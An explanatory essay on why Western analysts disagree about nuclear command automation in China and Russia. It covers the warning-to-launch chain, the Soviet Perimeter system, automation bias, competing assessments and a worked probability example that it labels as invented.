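# Why Western analysts disagree about the risk of nuclear automation in China and Russia

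## What is nuclear automation, and what would make it dangerous?

Nuclear automation is the use of machines to do part of the work of detecting a nuclear attack, deciding how to respond and sending orders to a state's forces. Some of it dates from the Cold War, when computers were already sorting warning data. Some is recent, mainly software that learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nuclear-armed states keep most of the details secret, so Western analysts who study China and Russia have little public evidence to work from. They disagree about whether either country would let a machine influence, or even make, a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

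Nuclear automation involves a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures it uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, cites an estimate that NC3 in the United States alone includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Software may run one part of the chain entirely and have no role in the next, so there is no single answer to whether a country has automated its NC3.

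### From sensor to launch order

The American chain is the best documented. It has six steps: detection, assessment, consultation, decision, transmission and firing.

Missile detection is already automated. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile in flight. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), processors compare the incoming data with preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, and automatically raise an alert when the data exceed them. As a safeguard, the United States requires at least two independent sensor systems to detect the threat before an alert goes out, so a satellite detection, for instance, needs confirmation from a radar or an aircraft.

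At the assessment step, officers must establish whether the alert is genuine and what is coming. Software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time left, then checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Human analysts verify the output. But as Saltini and colleagues point out, because time is short, pre-configured software does much of the calculation and also flags the information it rates most urgent. The software therefore has some influence, even at this early step, over what the analysts look at first.

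Consultation brings in senior commanders and the president. Machines draw the maps and displays, automatically track the readiness of the forces, and set out response options with their consequences. Planners write many of these options long before any crisis to save time. The new prospect is software that generates and re-ranks strike options during a crisis, as fresh intelligence arrives.

The president alone makes the decision. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). If the president wants to retaliate before they land, every step of the chain must be completed in that time. The *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information,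 review the options and choose. A machine could recommend a choice or, in principle, make it.

Once the president has chosen, software composes the authenticated launch message and the communications network carries it by several routes. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. Automation at this step speeds up the delivery of an order that a human has already given.

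The last step is firing, in which crews check that the order is authentic and carry it out. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) said that it had been technically possible for decades to build a launch sequence with no human in it. He added that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that such a system would be extremely foolhardy.

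### Four things that "automation" covers

People use "automation" for at least four different arrangements, and evidence that a country has adopted one may be a poor guide to whether it has adopted the others.

1. Fixed rules that pass on signals. A programmer writes an if/then statement: if the heat signature exceeds a certain value, alert the operator. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can test the system and trace its faults. Missile warning has relied on such rules since the Cold War. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early-warning systems that identify a launch and its trajectory by rules and then send the result to human operators for validation.
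2. Machine learning in early warning. Here the software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. This is the newer technology. One American example is Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Operators previously had to work with that data in separate systems.
3. Decision support, meaning software that sorts warning data or proposes options while a human decides. Trajectory calculators and launch-planning programs are old. Software that recommends a course of action within moments is new, and most of what analysts write about it concerns plans and expectations.
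4. Automated launch, meaning a launch order issued by a machine with no human decision at the time. This needs no modern AI at all. The usual reference point is Perimeter, a Cold War system that the Soviet Union built to send launch orders if an attack had destroyed its leadership.

Failures are easier to trace in a rule-based system than in one that learns from data, because someone can find the rule that failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of a workshop of some 30 nuclear and AI specialists, includes a warning that machine-learning models can behave in ways their designers never anticipated, because the behaviour comes from the data. Even experts often cannot fully explain why such a model produced a particular output, and an officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm could not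 do so.

Loose use of the labels also produces disagreements that may not be real. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States already uses "classic", rule-based AI to combine early-warning data. Three months later, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he probably knew about such uses. Perhaps he does not count if/then rules as AI. That would resolve most of the conflict, but not all of it, because the Federation also says the US military has used "narrow AI tools" for years, some of them inside the NC3 process.

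Translation can also mislead, because the Russian and Chinese words that English speakers translate as "automated" often mean computer-assisted, with people still running the system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems. The American definition includes the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. A Chinese article about automating nuclear command may therefore describe only a software upgrade.

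### Always and never

Feaver's "always/never dilemma" is the standard explanation for why a government might want a machine closer to the launch decision, even though strategic leaders have thought this foolhardy. A nuclear-armed state needs its weapons to always fire when the leadership orders it and never fire otherwise. The "always" requirement comes from deterrence, because an adversary that believes a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike first and early in a crisis. The "never" requirement comes from the consequences of a mistake, since a single unauthorised explosion could start an escalation that nobody can stop. In Feaver's account, a measure that serves one requirement can weaken the other.

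Central control helps ensure that nuclear weapons are never used by accident or without authorization. A leadership can store warheads apart from missiles, fit them with coded locks and require several layers of approval. These measures make theft, accidents and mutiny less likely. But central control also makes the arsenal slower to use, and only a few people, whom an enemy might kill, can order retaliation.

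Delegation means giving subordinates or a machine the authority to launch in advance. It serves "always", because commanders who already hold the authority can answer an attack even if the capital is destroyed. But it also adds people who might fire in confusion or without permission. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that the useful question is when a state delegates, since every state must eventually hand its weapons to the people who operate them. It can do so in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Waiting reduces the danger of unintended use but increases the danger that the state will be unable to reply to a first strike.

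Strict rules can also weaken control. Feaver told the senators about a "paradox of control," in which more restrictive rules give subordinates a stronger temptation to find work-arounds. Their superiors may not know about these work-arounds, so a safeguard may not operate in practice as it does on paper.

A machine with launch authority does not panic or mutiny, and its builders can put it where an enemy will struggle to reach it. On the "always" side, it might well outperform a human subordinate. But it lacks a person's ability to notice that something is wrong and stop, which is why Feaver wanted people in the sequence despite all their faults.

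How attractive the trade looks depends on the kind of attack a government fears, and three terms recur in that argument. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack, such as a submarine on patrol that fires its missiles after the enemy has destroyed the silos at home. Decapitation is a strike meant to kill a state's leaders or cut their links to the nuclear forces before they can order retaliation. For example, a missile from a nearby submarine might hit the capital before the president reaches a secure telephone. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, as when a president orders the silo missiles to fly while the incoming ones are still ten minutes away.

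American officials often prefer the phrase "launch under attack" for much the same thing. Su and colleagues consider that phrase misleading because the missiles would launch before any enemy warhead had exploded.

Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, argued for a delayed response but also set out the case for having the option to respond while under attack. A country with that option does not have to wait until it has lost most of its forces, its command system and perhaps its president. But the Council on Foreign Relations reports that supporters of the current US posture say US forces can withstand a first attack, so the president does not have to launch on a warning. A government that trusts its ability to strike back after an attack can treat an alarm as possibly false, while one that doubts its missiles or leaders would survive has reason to want faster warning, or a way of sending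 the launch order that does not depend on the leaders being alive.

### Why "human in the loop" settles little

Several nuclear-armed states have given some version of the common reassurance that a human will remain in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the system carries out its critical step. This excludes automated launch but leaves nearly everything else open.

Systems that keep a human in the loop can differ in how well that person can check the program's output. Suppose an officer has two minutes to confirm or reject a program's high-confidence warning of an attack, and a single screen showing only that warning. She has no way to find out whether the program is wrong, so her approval adds little. She would be better able to catch an error if she had an hour, the raw radar tracks, a second warning system built by different engineers, and colleagues to argue with.

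Real deadlines can be shorter than two minutes. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, one of the BrahMos cruise missiles India fired struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person could make a judgement in that time but could hardly deliberate over it.

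This kind of pressure encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For example, a duty officer might read "attack confirmed" on a display and report an attack even though his own radar operator sees nothing. Shanahan expects the tendency to be worst in a crisis, when time is short, the facts are ambiguous and stress is extreme. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop pointed to considerable research on people who follow a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. They also worried that operators who rely on software for years lose the skill to overrule it.

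The best-known counter-example is from the Soviet Union in 1983, when the partly automated Oko satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. His case shows that a sceptical human can recognise a false alarm, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show how another officer would respond to a better machine that had been correct for years.

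Training people to distrust machines doesn't solve the problem either. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that operators may also trust a system too little. If the system has detected a real attack, that error could be as grave as trusting a system too much.

It is also unclear where the loop begins. Governments have yet to specify which actions must stay in human hands, and a launch decision depends on many earlier judgements about what the sensors detected and which reports deserved attention. Shanahan worries less about a machine with launch authority, a danger he thinks is well understood and fairly easy to prohibit, than about AI in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems. Its output could influence a president's briefing without anyone in the room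 knowing, even though the president would still be in the loop and give the order.

Supporters of AI in NC3 reply that faster assessments can give leaders more time to think. That is plausible, and a warning system that filtered out false alarms more reliably would be a real gain. Yet some of the specialists at the Federation's workshop expected the extra time to disappear, because faster analysis may lead to faster decisions and the adversary may speed up in turn. SIPRI (2025) likewise warns that automated capabilities may raise the risk of miscalculation if they push decision-makers to react faster. Neither claim is based on experience of a nuclear crisis in which such software was used. The workshop participants did agree on a rough test, which is that a use is less worrying if people have the time and means to check the output. Software that predicts when a generator will need repair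 easily passes this test, but an attack assessment that arrives eight minutes before impact may not, even if a human makes the launch decision.

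## What do the competing assessments say, and where do they part?

Western writers on nuclear automation in China and Russia fall roughly into three camps. One considers automated launch in the country concerned very unlikely (a lower-risk assessment), and another considers it a serious possibility (a higher-risk assessment). A third worries more about decision support and says comparatively little about the odds of automated launch. Some of their disagreements arise because they are answering different questions.

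### The lower-risk assessment

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), P. W. Singer, an American writer on the future of war, says that probably no government will delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, "either now or in the future". His main reason is political. He thinks leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least inclined to do so. He also lists technical and legal obstacles. He grants that technology may advance and that governments can change or ignore laws, but he expects the politics to stay the same.

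Singer also makes a bolder claim, that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. He still thinks AI makes nuclear war more likely through its effects on people. An AI arms race makes governments feel less secure, deception and software errors lead them to misjudge each other, and fast manoeuvring weapons leave them less time to think.

Singer gives much more evidence about China than about Russia. On China, he cites the rule that gives launch authority to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. On Russia, he cites little beyond a remark by Vladimir Putin about leadership in AI and the Avangard hypersonic glider. He does not discuss Perimeter, the best-known system of the kind he thinks no government will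 adopt. His conclusion about Russia therefore rests almost entirely on his general view of how leaders behave.

### The higher-risk assessments

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find risky forms of automation. It also argues that a government that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on a military elite it distrusts.

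These claims are comparative, so a state can be more likely than others to automate and still be unlikely to do it. Although the paper falls in the higher-risk camp, Horowitz and his co-authors thought machine learning was too easy to fool for nuclear operations, and they expected risk-averse bureaucracies to be slow to adopt it there. By "autonomous system" they generally meant older software that follows if/then rules.

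Horowitz, who has since served as a US deputy assistant secretary of defense, returned to the subject this August in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Schwartz and Horowitz say that most leaders are unlikely to take the extreme step of automating nuclear use, but they name Russia as a country that could. They still list fear of decapitation as a motive, and they add coercion and the fear of a rapid conventional defeat.

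The coercion argument is that automation could make a nuclear threat more credible. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. NATO could doubt the threat because a human leader would know that carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. A computer programmed to fire when NATO troops move would do so regardless of that risk. By switching it on, the leader gives up the freedom to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

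In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) had already tested this by surveying more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the British public, using a version of the Estonian scenario set in 2030. Some respondents read that humans controlled the Russian threat, and others that a system would attack automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO intervention.

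Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would launch when the threat was automated, and members of parliament were nine points more willing to back down. But the parliamentarians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they were less sure of their estimates, and that this uncertainty made some of them more cautious. The automated threat also had a downside for Russia, because it left the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use.

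The experiment is decent evidence that an automated threat could give a state some leverage. It is much weaker evidence about what Russia will do, because it measured British reactions to a system that researchers told participants existed. It did not measure whether Russian leaders expect the same reaction or would risk an accident to get it. Schwartz and Horowitz also acknowledge that a state could bluff. If the benefit comes from being believed, Moscow has at least as much reason to claim it has such a system as to build one.

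The least hedged forecast is in the Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, written around the end of 2025 by Gordon Chang, a long-standing critic of the Chinese Communist Party. Chang says Russia has already put nuclear weapons under autonomous control through Perimeter. He infers that China will use AI for the same purpose, because in May 2024 it rejected American proposals to limit AI in nuclear launch.

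Chang supports his wider picture by quoting Richard Fisher, a China military analyst at the International Assessment and Strategy Center. Fisher says that Beijing favours nuclear arms control only for other countries, seeks nuclear superiority, and has probably tested components of nuclear weapons in secret. He does not make Chang's prediction about automated launch in the quoted remarks.

A larger problem with the inference is that Chang leaves out a later statement. In November 2024, six months after the refusal, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chang could fairly answer that the statement isn't binding and that outsiders can't easily check it. Those are reasons to give the statement little weight, but the refusal would still be weaker evidence than it was, because Beijing has since publicly softened it.

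His case is stronger where it overlaps with Horowitz and colleagues' work. He argues that killing China's leaders would be pointless if their deaths triggered an automatic strike, which gives any government that fears decapitation a motive to automate. He also points to repeated purges in the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. He reads the purges as a sign of instability, but they also reflect the sort of distrust between rulers and officers that might make automation attractive to the rulers.

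### The camp that fears decision support

Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker wrote *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the danger of any given use of AI depends on three things: the role humans keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders. A warning program that nothing else can contradict would be a single point of failure even if an officer reviewed its output. They also consider conventional weapons and sensors outside NC3 that could put nuclear forces at risk. Among other things, they recommend that Washington work out exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop.

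In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that decision support raises the risk of nuclear escalation mainly by weakening the conditions people need to exercise judgement, and less by removing people from the decision. They distinguish between software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends a response. Prediction works well for physical questions, such as where a missile will land, but badly for an adversary's intentions, which are usually what a leader in a crisis most wants to know. Even a system that only describes a situation can push its users towards escalation through its layout or choice of words.

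In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) observes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty seem to agree, at least implicitly, that humans must make the final decision. She considers that commitment insufficient. She judges AI integration by whether a failure of the AI could have catastrophic consequences, and she includes intelligence platforms outside NC3 because bad data from them can still reach decision-makers.

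The newer statements from this camp are similar in substance but more urgent. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into their nuclear command systems. Shanahan, who worries more about AI in intelligence systems than about a machine with launch authority, also belongs in this camp. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former US officials, treats the agreement between Washington and Beijing on human launch decisions as only a starting point.

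| Author | Country | Kind of automation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, 2026 | All nuclear states; evidence mostly American and Chinese | Automated launch | Very unlikely, especially under authoritarian leaders |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2019 | States that fear for their second strike, or fear a coup | Mostly rule-based systems, in warning, command and launch | Likelier than in secure states |
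| Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026 | Russia | Automated launch, partly as a means of coercion | Unlikely for most leaders, possible for Russia |
| Chang, about 2025 | Russia | Automated launch | Already in place |
| Chang, about 2025 | China | Automated launch using AI | Expected |
| CNAS, 2025 | China, Russia and the United States | AI in nuclear and conventional systems | Risk varies with human role, single points of failure and the offence-defence balance |
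| SIPRI, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states | Decision support and autonomous conventional weapons | Can raise escalation risk with humans still deciding |
| Saltini, 2025 | The five treaty nuclear powers | AI in and around NC3 | Pledges of human control are insufficient |
| Kimball, 2026 | China, Russia and the United States | Mainly decision support | A human in the loop is necessary but insufficient |

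### Disputes that vanish once the kind of automation is fixed

Much of the conflict in the table goes away if everyone has to talk about the same machine.

Horowitz's 2019 team and Singer broadly agree that a learning system is unfit to have launch authority, because an adversary could fool it by manipulating its inputs. Singer adds that no data exist for training a system to fight a nuclear war. But a rule such as "if these sensors detect an explosion and this link is dead, send the order" needs no training data. Singer's technical objections largely do not apply to these older, rule-based machines, which are mostly what Horowitz and colleagues were writing about.

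The disagreement over Perimeter is partly about what to call it. Chang calls the system autonomous, while Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous. In their account, once the leadership had switched it on, the system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then for a working link to the leaders. If it found no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter therefore falls just short of automated launch, if that term means that no human decides at the time. An analyst who counts Perimeter as automated launch will think automated launch a more realistic prospect than one who doesn't.

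Singer and the decision-support camp also disagree less than they seem to. Singer accepts that AI can deceive and mislead governments, but denies that a leader would defer to a machine. The problem SIPRI describes can arise without deference. Even a president who trusts only his own judgement has to base it on a briefing, and software may have selected what went into that briefing. Kimball sees a race to put AI into nuclear command systems, while Singer says militaries are spending billions on AI but not on nuclear decisions. These two claims could be largely compatible if the money goes into warning and intelligence.

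Analysts still disagree somewhat about how much such software will matter in practice, but that disagreement has little to do with whether a government would let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

Treating China and Russia as one case causes further confusion. Several authors judge them differently:

- Schwartz and Horowitz single out Russia as the state that might automate in order to coerce. They mention China mainly for the growth of its arsenal and its informal agreement with Washington.
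- SIPRI places Russia among the states that can launch within minutes and leave the decision to one leader. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, typically stores warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and may require a collective decision. A faulty warning would therefore have to survive longer in China before it did any damage. Singer disagrees about the collective decision, since he puts sole authority with the chairman.
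- Saltini notes that China joined the United States in the 2024 statement on human control but declined to sign a similar text at a summit on military AI that September. Russia has made no comparable statement, although she reports that Russian experts agree human judgement should stay central.
- A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Center says that Beijing is building capabilities "while declining to define the limits", whereas Moscow has advanced hypersonic and counterspace weapons that shorten the time for a human to verify an alert. That is a difference worth noticing, but Russian weapons put their time pressure mainly on Russia's adversaries. They are poor evidence that Russian leaders feel rushed.

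These corrections narrow the disagreement to whether Beijing or Moscow would let a machine, quite possibly a simple one, issue a launch order without a human decision at the time. Singer says they almost certainly would not, Schwartz and Horowitz think Russia might, and Chang thinks Russia already does and China will.

### Where the real dispute lies

A chain of three probabilities can show which beliefs separate a lower-risk analyst from a higher-risk one. For a state to adopt automated launch, its leaders must feel a need for it, they must permit it, and their engineers must be able to build it. The probability of adoption is then

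P(adoption) = P(need) × P(permission, given need) × P(capacity, given need and permission).

The two analysts and all the figures here are invented. Both analysts estimate the chance that the same country adopts automated launch within the same period. Analyst A thinks the leaders probably feel no need for it, would very likely refuse it even if they did, and have an even chance of being able to build it. Analyst B considers each step toward adoption more likely. The middle rows show how A's estimate changes when A uses one of B's figures and keeps the other two.

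| Chain | Need | Permission | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| A with B's need | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| A with B's permission | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| A with B's capacity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| Analyst B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 32% |

Permission changes A the most. The three swaps, made one at a time, add only 2.5, 6 and 0.9 percentage points, or 9.4 of the 30.5-point gap. The rest comes from the three differences multiplying one another, so percentage points are an awkward unit for dividing up the disagreement.

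Ratios work better for comparing the two answers. B's answer is about 21 times A's, which is the product of the ratios for need (2.67), permission (5) and capacity (1.6). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which attributes 53% of the gap to permission, 32% to need and 15% to capacity. If A and B wanted to argue productively, they should spend about half their time on whether the leaders would allow automation.

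Real authors' arguments fit loosely onto the same chain. Singer's argument is mostly about permission, which he puts close to zero. Horowitz and his co-authors, writing in 2019, concentrated on need but allowed that distrust of the officer corps could also raise permission. Chang assumes both are high in China. None of them attaches a probability to the claim, so the invented shares do not measure the actual debate.

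The chain can also mislead, because its steps affect one another. A leadership that fears decapitation feels more need for an automatic system and is also readier to permit one. Suppose A's 0.1 was an estimate of how often leaders would permit automated launch in general, whether or not they felt the need. Suppose A also believes that leaders who feel no need would permit it only 1% of the time. For the overall figure to be 10%, leaders who do feel the need must permit it 31% of the time, since 0.3 × 0.31 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.1. A should have used 31% in the chain, because that step applies only to leaders who feel the need. The result would then be 0.3 × 0.31 × 0.5, or 4.65%, about three times the original estimate.

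The same dependence makes it misleading to change one estimate while holding the others fixed. If a new threat raised need from 0.3 to 0.8 and permission from 0.1 to 0.2, A's answer would rise to 8%, double what the table gives for the change in need alone. Part of what looks like a disagreement about permission may therefore be a disagreement about how threatened leaders feel. Capacity is also linked to permission, since leaders are unlikely to permit a system that they expect to malfunction.

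A state could also come close to automated launch without passing through the chain, by keeping an officer at the console while gradually taking away the time and information he would need to refuse. No leader would have permitted automated launch, and formally the state would still not have it.

### What follows for Western policy

Analysts who think states automate mainly out of need should want Western governments to avoid threatening their adversaries' leaders and retaliatory forces. The United States has done something similar before. According to Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, after it learned about Perimeter it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that secure second-strike forces reduce the temptation to automate. By that reasoning, a larger and harder-to-destroy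 Chinese arsenal would give Beijing less reason to automate, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for Washington.

Someone whose conclusion depends on permission will care more about rules. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral ban on automated launch, which signatories would also write into their own laws, and public threats of sanctions against states that break it. They admit that verification might be impossible but expect cheating to carry greater consequences after a formal promise. Kimball wants regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. Singer sees little value in bans. He thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide, and he would rather regulate hypersonic weapons.

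Even a 1.5% probability is high for an event that could kill millions, and a government that has no wish to automate gives up little by promising not to, so a low probability does not settle the matter in Singer's favour. His better argument is that diplomats who spend a summit on automated launch may have no time left to discuss missiles that already exist.

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, drew a very different conclusion from the threat, suggesting in August 2019 that the United States might need an automatic system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were cutting American warning time so far that a president might have at most six minutes to decide. Deterrence might fail, they argued, if an adversary believed the president could not respond in time.

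Lowther and McGiffin considered three conventional ways to deal with the shortage of time to respond to an attack. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate. It could strike first on intelligence that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. The fourth option was an NC3 system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the AI would detect the attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

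The article is more hedged than its title. It calls AI "no panacea" and mainly urges planners to take shrinking decision time seriously, whichever option they choose. One passage suggests that AI may be best suited to assisting humans, which would make it decision support. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), a report on the idea in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sums it up as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly describes the boldest version, though it leaves out the president's advance instructions.

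O'Brien replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an American Dead Hand should remain a "dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz answered the proposal again this year, arguing that NATO countries should refuse to automate launch because of the dangers of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation, and should rely on forces that can survive an attack. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress called for a human in the loop.

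Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated the argument for survivable forces, which was the first of their own alternatives. They objected that relying on these forces meant accepting the deaths of many Americans in the opening strike, possibly with the loss of the leadership, and would require a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The cost is a serious objection, but the deaths are a weaker one because an automatic response would not stop warheads already in flight. It would save those people only by deterring the attack, which survivable forces are also supposed to do.

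Saltini warns that when one nuclear power adopts AI, its rivals may feel compelled to match it, counter it or revise their own doctrines. Lowther and McGiffin assume that Russia and China lack the moral scruples that hold Americans back. If they are right, an American automatic system would be especially likely to lead Russia and China to build their own, because it would give two governments with few objections to automation a new reason to adopt it.

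## Would the Chinese Communist Party let a machine share control of nuclear weapons?

The two invented analysts disagreed most about whether a machine would be allowed to share control of nuclear weapons, which in China would be the Communist Party's decision. Both sides start from the Party's insistence on control. For that reason, Singer expects that Beijing will never let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But a leader who distrusts his generals might also find an automated launch system appealing because it has no ambitions of its own.

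### How the Party controls the weapons

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Party rather than the state. The Party runs it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), whose chairman, Xi Jinping, is also the Party's general secretary. Under the commission's "chairman responsibility system", he is in charge of everything it does, and the other members can advise him but not outvote him.

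It is less certain whether Xi could order a nuclear launch alone. Singer says he could. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, concludes from PLA textbooks, official histories and military newspapers that leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest political body, must authorise any alert or use of nuclear weapons. That rule may not constrain Xi much if nobody on either body would contradict him. On both accounts, a new launch arrangement could hardly go ahead against his wishes.

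Below the commission, the Party relies on people watching other people. According to *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), political commissars work alongside commanders, typically at the same grade and rank, to make sure units follow the Party's ideology and orders. The commander handles training and fighting. To act on his own, he would have to win over his commissar or get round him.

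Control over nuclear missiles is tighter still. Regional commands direct most of the PLA in wartime, but the CMC has directly commanded the missile force, now called the Rocket Force, since 1967. According to Cunningham, an order would probably pass from the CMC to its Joint Operations Command Center, then to Rocket Force headquarters, a missile base and the launch units. An automated network also lets headquarters send the order straight to a brigade, battalion or launch company.

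As its strictest safeguard, China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Missile units receive warheads only after the CMC and the Politburo order a higher alert level, so a brigade commander who mutinied in peacetime would have no nuclear warheads for his missiles. At the second of three alert levels, the units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so.

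Chinese leaders kept storing warheads apart from missiles even after this had probably stopped being necessary. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with coded locks and did not get it. Cunningham thinks China then developed its own, perhaps with Russian help. Such locks should prevent unauthorised use even when the warhead is on the missile. Because separate storage makes the force easier to destroy in a first strike, she infers that Chinese leaders put strict control ahead of survivability when the two conflict. She also found no evidence that they had given subordinates advance authority to launch if an attack killed the leadership.

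A critic in The Washington Times (2019) called this mainstream view "almost certainly wrong", arguing that Beijing hides its real nuclear plans behind disinformation. The warning is fair for launch plans, which Beijing can keep secret, but storage is harder to disguise because it needs depots, transport and handling units.

China has probably begun to move away from storing its warheads separately from its missiles. In *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a shift from low alert status towards rapid response, combat readiness and possibly launch on warning. SIPRI estimated the same year that China might be keeping some warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time, perhaps 24 out of about 500. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, quotes a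 Chinese government white paper from November 2025 that lists "rapid response" among the capabilities China wants.

China's new silos and submarines also give it a reason to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime. A silo is a fixed target, so its missile is of little use in a surprise attack on China if the warhead is stored under a mountain in another province. Submarines have to carry their warheads on patrol because they can't collect them from storage in Shaanxi once they are at sea.

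Placing warheads on missiles weakens the claim that the Party will never trade a greater risk of unauthorised use for speed. But it is not evidence that anyone outside Beijing, human or machine, can launch, because a coded lock can still leave the decision there.

### Why software might fare no better than the generals

Analysts who see a lower risk argue that the Party guards launch authority more closely than any other power. As far as outsiders can tell, it has given none of that authority in advance even to generals whom it picked, promoted and watched for decades. It can keep those generals obedient by controlling their careers and by investigating or imprisoning them, but none of these methods works on a program. If the Party withholds launch authority from people it can punish, it should be even less willing to give it to software.

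Singer adds in his AI Frontiers essay that China's whole approach to military AI reflects a wish to control operations from Beijing, and that its leaders want machines that follow the chairman's orders. The history of the missile force, as Cunningham describes it, fits this quite well. After 1973 the military decided that the force would build an automated command system. In a test launch in 1985, a Chinese-character computer relayed the commander's spoken instructions, and by about 1998 the system had reached every unit. Distant commanders can now watch launch preparations by live video. These systems automate communication or supervision, and none of them lets a computer issue an order on its own.

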